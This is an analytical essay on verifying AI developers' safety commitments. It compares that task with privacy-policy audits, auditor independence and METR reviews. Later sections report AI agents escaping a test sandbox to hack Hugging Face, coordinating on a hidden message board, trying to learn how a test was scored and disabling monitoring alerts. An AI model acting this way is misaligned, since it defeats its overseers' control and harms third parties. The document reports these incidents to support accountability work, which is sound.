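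Having a separate legal framework also makes it harder to punish a developer for breaching its more ambitious one. In February 2026, the Midas Project treated the *Preparedness Framework* as legally binding on OpenAI. If the same dispute arose now, OpenAI could answer that its legal framework is a different document. The Midas Project might respond that OpenAI describes the two as jointly setting out its practices, but no court has decided whether that is enough. We would expect this two-document pattern if SB 53's penalties lead developers to put few definite rules in the binding text, although two companies are little evidence.

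A checker should assess each release against both the developer's legal framework and its more detailed one, and report the results separately. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework, because that framework was designed to be easy to satisfy. Passing it would be only weak evidence that the company follows the detailed one.

### What a list of alleged breaches can show

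Vague terms cause most of the difficulty in checking the cases above. "Large-scale", "sufficiently minimize", "material increase" and "where appropriate" all let the developer say it kept its word. Stelling and colleagues found that many aspects of the frameworks are missing or under-specified, so a checker will meet this problem at most companies. A developer can also avoid breaches by making its promises vaguer, and xAI is easier to fault than Google largely because xAI committed to a number.

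The developer being checked also writes the evidence. The strongest points against OpenAI on GPT-5.3-Codex came from its own system card, including where it admitted that its monitoring was inadequate for a formal report and that it lacked robust tests of autonomy. The Midas Project would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had left these out, and if OpenAI had rated the model below High, the condition it was accused of breaking would not have applied. The method therefore works best against candid developers, and it gives developers that want to avoid accusations a reason to disclose less.

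Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a checker who relies on the system card can't detect such a judgement, because the card would just list the model as below the threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, gave GPT-5.3-Codex the higher rating on uncertain evidence.

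Watchdogs also choose their cases. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its list contains the releases that looked worst. Gallagher describes "a consistent pattern" in which commitments give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The cases show that this may happen, but not how often, because nobody appears to have published a count of the conditions that developers met. Three breaches would be much more alarming among five conditions than among 300.

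A proper count would give a range. If N conditions applied, a developer left U of them unmet, and D were disputed or undeterminable, then:

Lowest possible breach rate = U / N

Highest possible breach rate = (U + D) / N

For the five GPT-5.3-Codex conditions in the table, U is 0 and D is 2, so the breach rate lies between 0 and 40%. Two of the three conditions marked as met were easy to meet, since almost any effort counts as a contribution to cyberdefence and OpenAI already published system cards. The rate would be more informative if it counted only promises that could have delayed or changed a release.

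The COMPare project avoided choosing its cases by checking every trial that five medical journals published over six weeks. Researchers could do the same for AI by checking every major release from a fixed set of developers over a year. Two people would extract the conditions from each framework before reading the system cards, so that the cards cannot influence how they interpret the conditions. They would also mark the cards independently and publish their agreement rate. There are few enough releases for this to be feasible, but the checkers would have to save each framework and card on the day of release, because developers revise both. For example, OpenAI amended the Astra card on three days in its first month.

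## Comparing documents with observed behaviour: the evidence from privacy policies

Anyone who checks an AI release against a safety framework has to rely on what the developer wrote about itself. Privacy researchers are in a better position because much of the data collection they study happens on devices they can buy. A privacy policy states publicly what personal data a company collects and who receives it. Researchers can install an app, record the data that leaves the phone, and compare it with the policy.

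### How the comparison works

Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, give the example of Furby BOOM!, a game with more than 10 million downloads. Its publisher wrote in the privacy policy that its apps sent no device ID to anyone. But when an automated tool ran the game, the game sent the phone's IMEI, a serial number unique to the handset, to Unity, which makes the game's underlying software.

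Andow and colleagues built a program called PoliCheck to find such contradictions automatically. It works in four steps:

1. Software converts each relevant sentence of the policy into a record of who does or doesn't collect which data. The Furby BOOM! sentence becomes "third parties, do not collect, device ID".
2. An automated tool opens the app on a modified phone, taps through it, and records what it sends.
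3. Software matches each internet address to a company and each piece of data to a type, which gives pairs such as "Unity, IMEI".
4. The program compares the two sets of records, using a list of which terms include others. An IMEI is a kind of device ID and Unity is a third party, so the policy sentence covers this transmission and denies it.

PoliCheck then puts the disclosure of each transmission in one of five classes. The disclosure is clear if the policy names the exact data and recipient, and vague if it covers them only in broad terms, such as "information" shared with "third parties". It is ambiguous if two sentences contradict each other, omitted if no sentence covers the transmission, and incorrect if the policy denies it.

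Reading the policy is difficult even for people. Zimmeck, Story and colleagues (2019), in *MAPS*, had a lawyer label 350 policies and two law students label 35 of them again. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.78, just short of the usual standard for good agreement, and was only 0.49 on whether third parties received the SIM card's serial number. Software makes cruder mistakes. If a policy says "we collect your device ID" and the app sends the ID to an advertiser, a program that ignores the recipient will wrongly treat the transmission as disclosed. Andow and colleagues estimated that programs that ignore both recipients and negations would wrongly accept 37.1% of transmissions to third parties.

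Researchers can observe an app's behaviour by reading its code or by running it. Reading the code produces false alarms, because it may contain instructions that never run, or that read a phone's location without sending it anywhere. Running the app captures real transmissions, but an automated tool misses those from screens it never reaches. In one test, such a tool produced only 61% of the network traffic that students produced by using the same apps by hand, partly because many apps required a login. Neither method shows what happens to the data once it reaches the company's servers.

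### What the audits found

The largest study is by Zimmeck and colleagues, who analysed the code of 1,035,853 free Android apps in the spring of 2018. About 49% had no link to a privacy policy, although 89% of all the apps appeared to access at least one of the kinds of data in the study. Some 15.3% of apps used location data, and about four in five of those (12.1% of all apps) used it in at least one way that no policy mentioned. Newer apps were more likely to have a policy but also had more undisclosed practices per app, because they accessed more data.

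Andow and colleagues studied 13,796 Android apps and found that 42.4% sent data in ways that their privacy policies omitted or denied. They excluded apps that sent no data during the test and apps without a readable English policy, so this is not a rate for all apps. Only 5.2% of the apps sent data that their policy denied sending, which is the more serious failure. At least 37 of the 42.4 percentage points therefore come from apps whose policies only omitted something.

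The publishers of about half the apps avoided both failures by writing vaguely. Only 223 of the 45,603 transmissions (0.5%) had a clear disclosure. PoliCheck treats a vague disclosure as consistent with the app's behaviour, so a company can make a flag less likely by using broader terms.

In December 2020, Apple introduced privacy labels, short standard lists of the data an app collects and the purposes, to make disclosure simpler. Developers fill them in, and Apple states that it has not verified them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Lalaine*, ran 5,102 iPhone apps and found that 3,423 (67%) had labels that did not match their behaviour. The apps most often sent data that the label left out, but 1,628 declared the wrong purpose. The researchers chose apps that were more likely to have problems, for example because the label disagreed with the privacy policy, so 67% overestimates the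 rate for the whole App Store.

Of the 3,281 apps that left data out of the label, 2,346 had a label that agreed with the privacy policy, because the policy left the data out too. A researcher who compared only the two documents would have found nothing wrong with these apps.

Many of the developers probably did not know that their labels were wrong. They build apps partly from other companies' code, such as advertising or analytics packages, which may collect data on its own. Suppliers of such packages publish guides telling developers what to declare, but Xiao and colleagues found that 14 of the 18 guides they examined were incomplete, incorrect or vague. For example, Flurry's analytics package collected precise locations through 76 apps, but its guide did not tell developers to declare location. Deliberate deception is harder to rule out for the 347 developers who declared that data was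 for running the app when it was for advertising.

Labels may be more accurate elsewhere. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) compares Spanish apps' network traffic with their policies and with the similar labels on Google Play. It finds that 491 apps sent data their policies omitted, but that the labels broadly matched the traffic. One developer's documents can evidently differ in accuracy.

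### Cookie banners that record a refusal as consent

Websites in the European Union need visitors' consent for tracking cookies, the small files that advertisers use to follow people around the web. A site that offers a "reject" button makes a specific promise, which researchers can test without interpreting a long policy. They can click the button and see what the site records.

Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, compared the choices made on cookie banners with the consent that was stored. They could do this because much of the advertising industry stores consent in a standard format, a string of characters in the browser that lists the advertisers and purposes the visitor has accepted. They found 1,426 European websites with banners that used this format, and tested refusals on the 560 in languages they could read. On 27 of these (5%), the browser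 stored full consent after the visitor had refused. Of all 1,426 sites, 141 (10%) stored consent before the visitor had chosen anything.

Matte and colleagues found at least one suspected violation on 54% of the 560 sites, but this includes 236 sites that had preselected the options for accepting. Preselection is probably unlawful, but visitors can see it, whereas they cannot see a false record of consent. A false record also spreads, because advertisers read the stored string to learn whether they may track somebody. Matte and colleagues saw 38 sites pass consent to known trackers although the visitor had refused.

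### How many alarms are false

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 apps breach their policies, and that a detector catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other apps.

Correct flags = 100 × 90% = 90

False alarms = 900 × 5% = 45

The detector classified 94.5% of all the apps correctly, but a third of its 135 flags were wrong. Most of the apps should not be flagged, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

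The same thing happened when Zimmeck and colleagues checked their program by hand on a sample of 100 apps, some of which they could not fully test. The table compares the hypothetical detector with their results for two kinds of undisclosed third-party access. The flag counts are calculated from their published rates.

| | Invented detector | Device IDs | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apps with a known answer** | 1,000 | 79 | 83 |
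| **Apps with a real problem** | 100 | 58 | 3 |
| **Real problems flagged** | 90 | 50 | 2 |
| **Other apps wrongly flagged** | 45 (5%) | 2 (10%) | 5 (6%) |
| **Share of flags that were wrong** | 33% | 4% | 71% |

The program was slightly less likely to flag a compliant app over phone numbers than over device IDs. But undisclosed access to phone numbers was rare, so most of the phone-number flags were wrong. A count of "potential violations" therefore means little unless researchers also estimate how common real violations are.

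They can correct the total if they have measured the detector's error rates on a sample checked by hand:

True breach rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the invented example, this gives (13.5% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 10%, the correct rate. But the formula does not identify the 45 wrongly flagged apps, so anyone who wants to accuse a particular company still has to check its case by hand.

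Andow and colleagues checked 153 of PoliCheck's results by hand and found 139 correct (90.8%). PoliCheck was right in 35 of the 38 cases where it reported that a policy denied a transmission, but in only 18 of the 25 where it reported an omission. Most of the errors on omissions occurred because the policy had spread the disclosure over several sentences. The 42.4% figure is probably too high because it rests mainly on omissions, although counting transmissions that the tool never triggered would raise it.

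About 89% of the flags from Xiao and colleagues' program were correct, but the program missed many of the problems that students found by using the apps. The paper reports a detection rate of 60.6%, though its counts imply about 55%. An app without a flag may therefore still have an inaccurate label.

### What happened after the violations came to light

Researchers have rarely gone back to see whether the companies they flagged changed anything. Zimmeck and colleagues left repeated scans for future work, and Xiao and colleagues were still reporting their findings to Apple and the developers when they published. Even a corrected label would be ambiguous evidence of changed conduct, because a developer can make the label accurate by adding "location" to the list and continue collecting locations.

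Regulators have used the method to decide where to look. Zimmeck and colleagues worked with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on nine popular children's apps, in which their program reported 60 data practices. They checked these by hand and confirmed 47, rejected 10 and could not settle three. One app had a one-line policy stating that it collected no personal information, but code inside it accessed device IDs and cookies. Proving a breach of the children's privacy law, however, would have required evidence that the data left the phone, which the program could not supply.

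*Automated Analysis of Privacy Requirements for Mobile Apps*, by Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues, opens with the example of Snapchat. The company said in its privacy policy that it did not access users' locations, but its Android app sent them. The FTC brought a case over this and other statements, and in 2014 Snapchat settled and accepted 20 years of independent privacy monitoring.

The best evidence on what happens after enforcement comes from cookie banners. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 European countries from 2018 to 2024. Among sites where they found a banner throughout that period, the share that offered a way to reject cookies rose from 2.94% to 30.66%.

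In May 2021 the campaign group noyb targeted 500 websites that used cookie banners from OneTrust, a large supplier. It wrote to the owners before filing formal complaints, and by August they had corrected 42% of the cases. Nobody tracked a matched group of sites that noyb had not contacted. But the general trend is unlikely to explain most of the corrections, because only about 9% of sites in the study gained a reject option even in the nine months of fastest change.

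The French regulator, the CNIL, fined Google and Meta on 31 December 2021 for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Dimova and colleagues found that the share of French sites in their study with a reject option then rose by 16% by March 2022 and by another 22% by September. They saw no such jump after the CNIL published its recommendations in 2020, or when its grace period for following them ended in 2021. This suggests the fines mattered more than the guidance, although one of the paper's authors works for the CNIL.

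Across 23 countries, however, the presence of a reject option correlated more strongly with published guidance (r = 0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (r = 0.42). Slovakia had no recorded cases and no guidance, yet its reject-option rate was 43%, slightly above France's. Dimova and colleagues suggest that enforcement spilled over from other countries. If so, Slovakia is a poor measure of what happens without enforcement.

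They also measured only whether a banner had a reject option, not whether the site honoured it. The fines may have led site owners to fix the part that regulators and researchers can see most easily, while some sites kept recording refusals as consent.

### Rerunning an AI developer's tests

The privacy method only partly carries over to AI, and the first difference is what counts as a breach. Privacy laws commonly require companies to disclose what they collect, so an omission can be a violation. An AI developer may usually leave things out of a system card, so an outsider has to find something that contradicts the card. If Andow and colleagues had counted only contradictions, their headline figure would have been 5.2%.

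Outsiders can look for contradictions by rerunning a developer's published tests. They need the same questions, version of the model, tools, instructions and number of attempts, and they have to allow for chance. If a model has a true rate p on a test of n questions, the standard error of the measured rate is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

xAI reported a 49% dishonesty rate for Grok 4.1 Thinking, just under its limit of 50%, and a result that close to the limit is hard to verify. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, so an honest rerun could easily give anything from 46% to 52%. A rerun would show that xAI's figure was wrong if the true rate were 72%, but it could not establish whether the model was under the limit.

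In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez tested OpenAI's well-known claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a US bar exam. OpenAI had made the claim in the technical report released with the model's system card. Martínez obtained the same multiple-choice score, but the top 10% ranking was misleading because it was based on a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it. Compared with first-time candidates, GPT-4 ranked at about the 62nd percentile.

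In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In a second rerun, done when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, got about 10%. The announcement may still have been accurate, because Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of the problems, and the released model was not the same as the one OpenAI tested in December. The announcement was not a system card, but a card can mislead in the same way if its results come from a version that the public never receives.

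A researcher who finds that an app contradicts its privacy policy can keep a copy of that exact app. Most leading AI models run on the developer's servers, where the developer can update or withdraw them, so a test repeated later may be run on a different version. The exceptions are models whose weights anyone can download.

Outsiders also cannot rerun tests that developers keep private. OpenAI reported in a system card that o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test of facts about people, but did not release the questions. Developers have better reasons to withhold tests for dangerous knowledge. They often run those tests on a version of the model without its trained refusals, to see what it could do, so an outsider who put the same questions to the public product would mostly measure how often it refuses to answer.

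### Checking whether a safeguard is there

A researcher can sometimes confirm that a promised safeguard exists by using the product normally. For example, the White House commitments included marking AI-generated images. Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators for *Missing the Mark* (2025) and found adequate machine-readable marks in only a minority of them. This test resembles a privacy audit, because the evidence is in a file the researcher has downloaded, and gives better evidence than the disclosure scores for the same commitments.

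Many of the most important commitments concern what happens inside the company, such as how it uses unreleased models, conducts training and monitors staff and systems, which is hard for outsiders to observe. Privacy researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Xiao and colleagues did not check whether apps linked data to people's identities, because companies usually do this on their servers.

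For GPT-5.3-Codex, an outsider with an account could confirm parts of the conditions already marked as met, such as the trained refusals. But testing the public product would not show whether the two open conditions are met, because both concern OpenAI's own systems.

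## Evidence from inside the company: reviewers, internal audits and lawsuits

Outsiders cannot detect some errors in a developer's published documents, even by reading them carefully or testing the product. In 2026, Anthropic found such an error in its own assessment of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon.

### A risk rating that Anthropic had to correct

Anthropic protects its more capable models with classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block answers that would help someone make biological weapons. It first released a model with these safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic also uses contractors, employed by outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers.

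According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vendors had vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped somebody trying to build a weapon. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find a suspicious conversation later without searching the raw transcripts.

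Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. In that report, Anthropic examined how easily attackers could find "universal jailbreaks", prompts that reliably defeat the safeguards. It did not consider the contractor platforms, where nobody needed a jailbreak, and it rated the risk as very low. In August it revised its rating for February to low. (It also raised its rating for a different danger, misaligned models, from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for that change.)

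The February report was therefore inaccurate but apparently not dishonest, since Anthropic seems not to have known about the gap. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably cover such a mistake. None of the outside methods would have caught it, because someone testing the public product would have found the classifiers working, and someone comparing the report with Anthropic's framework would have read a confident statement that they were in place.

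The reassuring part of the correction also depends on Anthropic's own work. The company used one of its models to check everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 were deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But reading flagged transcripts can't reveal how many harmful ones the model failed to flag.

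Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had other, similar problems it didn't know about. It had already found one in April, when an outsider tipped it off that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological classifiers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions another case, in which models in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access and hacked real websites three times. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and look.

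Anthropic also ran an internal audit in which it gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft section of the August report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. In a 24-minute review, the model found the section largely faithful but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident in full when it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. The criticisms are fairly credible because Anthropic published them against its own interest. The positive verdict deserves less weight because one of Anthropic's models was reviewing Anthropic's claims about its models.

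The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other developers may still have similar gaps that they haven't looked for or haven't disclosed.

### What an invited reviewer can see

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports using unpublished material. For a pilot review of a sabotage report, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and evidence the company had used to decide that a model was below a capability threshold. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review. For the next sabotage report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR (2026) also assessed whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

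METR's most critical review concerned the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The models had reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

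METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that the evidence was inadequate. The lowest answer available to the 16 people surveyed was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance of crossing the threshold was 40%, which is not a very low risk, they would all have chosen that answer. Five people first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned, only from its correspondence with the company, that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

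METR also thought the survey's wording could have nudged people towards low answers. The survey's title referred to the threshold Anthropic wanted to rule out, and the key table covered abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic planned to correct its description of the missing answer.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, and the model had been on sale for months without credible reports that it was automating research in any dangerous field. Most of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic published its report, so the company had reached a conclusion that was probably right without showing enough to justify it. Readers would not have learned this from a review that judged only the final rating.

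METR also took some things on trust. It received only summaries of the follow-up conversations and did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave so much internal evidence out of the public report. An invited reviewer can judge whether the evidence it receives supports a claim but can't easily find out what it hasn't received. METR did not review the sections on biological and chemical weapons, which contained the error about the contractor platforms. Even if it had, it might have missed the error, because Anthropic had apparently not noticed the gap when the review began in March.

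The timing also limited the review. METR started on 6 March, after the model's release, and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April, so the review could improve the document but could not have delayed the release.

### More access, more redactions

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. According to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the power to require redactions.

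Five days after the announcement, METR published a lighter review that it had agreed to earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on the internal version of the August report.

METR had much more information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by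 a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The table compares the terms of the three most recent reviews.

| | May 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Whether models could automate research | The risk from misaligned models | How much faster Anthropic's models are improving |
| **What METR saw** | Supplementary documents, answers and summaries | The internal version of the Risk Report | Internal data, interviews and a private version of the Risk Report |
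| **Anthropic's power over the text** | Redact or veto | Redact or veto | Redact non-public information |
| **What Anthropic redacted** | Nothing | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted heavily only when METR had seen a lot, so the absence of redactions in the earlier reviews does not show that Anthropic was more open then. In November METR could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it contains. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern for a company worried about the pace of AI, but the same redactions would also suit a company that wants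 to protect its lead.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly credited AI with significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It considered a figure above two plausible, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been literally accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

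The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing is consistent with METR having influenced the decision, but Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

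Other developers have also let METR review them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risk that AI agents inside the companies could escape their control. Anthropic has gone further by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand an outside audit of the company's Risk Reports. The trust had not used this power when the August report came out.

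### Who pays the auditor

METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the November assessment but no other payment from the company. The best evidence on whether payment matters comes from Gujarat, India, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who therefore risked losing a client by reporting bad results.

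Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules for two years and left the rest under the old system. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

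Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but when the researchers had the smoke measured again, 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by honest error. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules made such false reports about 80% less likely, which would reduce the rate to roughly 6%.

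The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. (A standard deviation measures how much pollution normally varies between plants.) Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose if the regulator learned the truth. Because plants were assigned to the new rules at random, the other 240 give a good estimate of what would have happened without the rules. None of the evidence about AI developers in the previous sections has such a comparison group.

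The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. The random assignment, repeated measurements and bonus for accuracy may each have mattered as much. But auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in honesty between firms don't explain the result.

More inspection is not enough by itself. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports another experiment with Gujarat's regulator, which inspected a random group of plants much more often. The inspectors found more violations, but average pollution hardly changed, because most of the extra violations were not serious enough for the regulator to punish.

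The White House accord resembles Gujarat's old system in that AI companies are to hire their own auditors. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition, but it needs Anthropic's permission to see anything, and a reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Even so, METR published its finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate when Anthropic still had the right to veto the review.

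The Gujarat rules could be adapted to AI. A public body could assign reviewers, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. The repeat tests would be harder to arrange than a second smoke measurement, because the second team would need access to the same internal model with the same tools.

### What staff can reveal

Employees can describe how a developer reached a decision, which documents often omit. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI employees said the company had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Readers of the model's system card could not have learned about this pressure. The dispute was partly about whether a rushed test counts as complete.

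Public resignations usually provide less specific evidence. According to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO (2026), an Anthropic researcher announced in September that he was resigning because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. His resignation shows that an informed person was worried, but not whether Anthropic kept a particular promise. People who resign in protest are also not representative of staff, and those who stay have reasons not to criticise their employer. Until journalists exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their vested equity.

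SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't retaliate if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the employee who reported monthly updates, and pass the reports to directors and officers at least quarterly. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports employees make to the state, which could show how often insiders allege breaches.

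The protection does not cover contractors or most engineers, who have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. This is a serious limitation because contractors used the platforms where Anthropic's classifiers were off, and some exploited the access key for Mythos Preview.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A government can force a company to hand over evidence it would withhold from a reviewer. California has begun to do this after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the most serious known case of AI agents escaping their developer's control.

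OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in a supposedly isolated environment. Agents running on the models got past the controls, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face.

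Hugging Face investigated and concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR also investigated the incident and reported in August that most of the agents seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could see what happened on its own servers, but explaining why it happened required evidence from the agents' reasoning and messages.

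### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. Everything in the complaint is an allegation until OpenAI admits it or a court finds it proved.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed its public products' safeguards during these tests and used an environment that the models could escape. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

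The complaint alleges that OpenAI's statements about monitoring and secure testing were misleading, and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. The first claim may be easier to prove because the state can compare OpenAI's public assurances with what happened, whereas the internal policies are private and OpenAI would have to hand them over.

According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two figures may be based on different definitions, but if they count the same kind of event, the public knew about at most a third of them. Some of the 80 may have been trivial. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, and answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts,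 other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

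Anthropic's problems support OpenAI's point that other developers also have flawed controls, but they don't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own controls. OpenAI's stronger defense is how much it disclosed. The complaint draws on OpenAI's reports, including one from October in which, according to Boone, OpenAI said that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, some of the best evidence against OpenAI comes from documents it chose to publish.

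California is asking the court to stop the alleged practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But courts can also count violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger.

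### What a subpoena can reach

The FTC is collecting similar evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it can use before filing a case. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. These details come from a single unnamed source.

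The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices, so it makes sense for it to ask for marketing materials and incident records together. It can then compare what a company told its customers with what staff were writing to each other at the time. American states made much the same comparison in their 1990s lawsuits against the tobacco industry, which produced millions of pages showing that companies had privately known far more about addiction and disease than they admitted.

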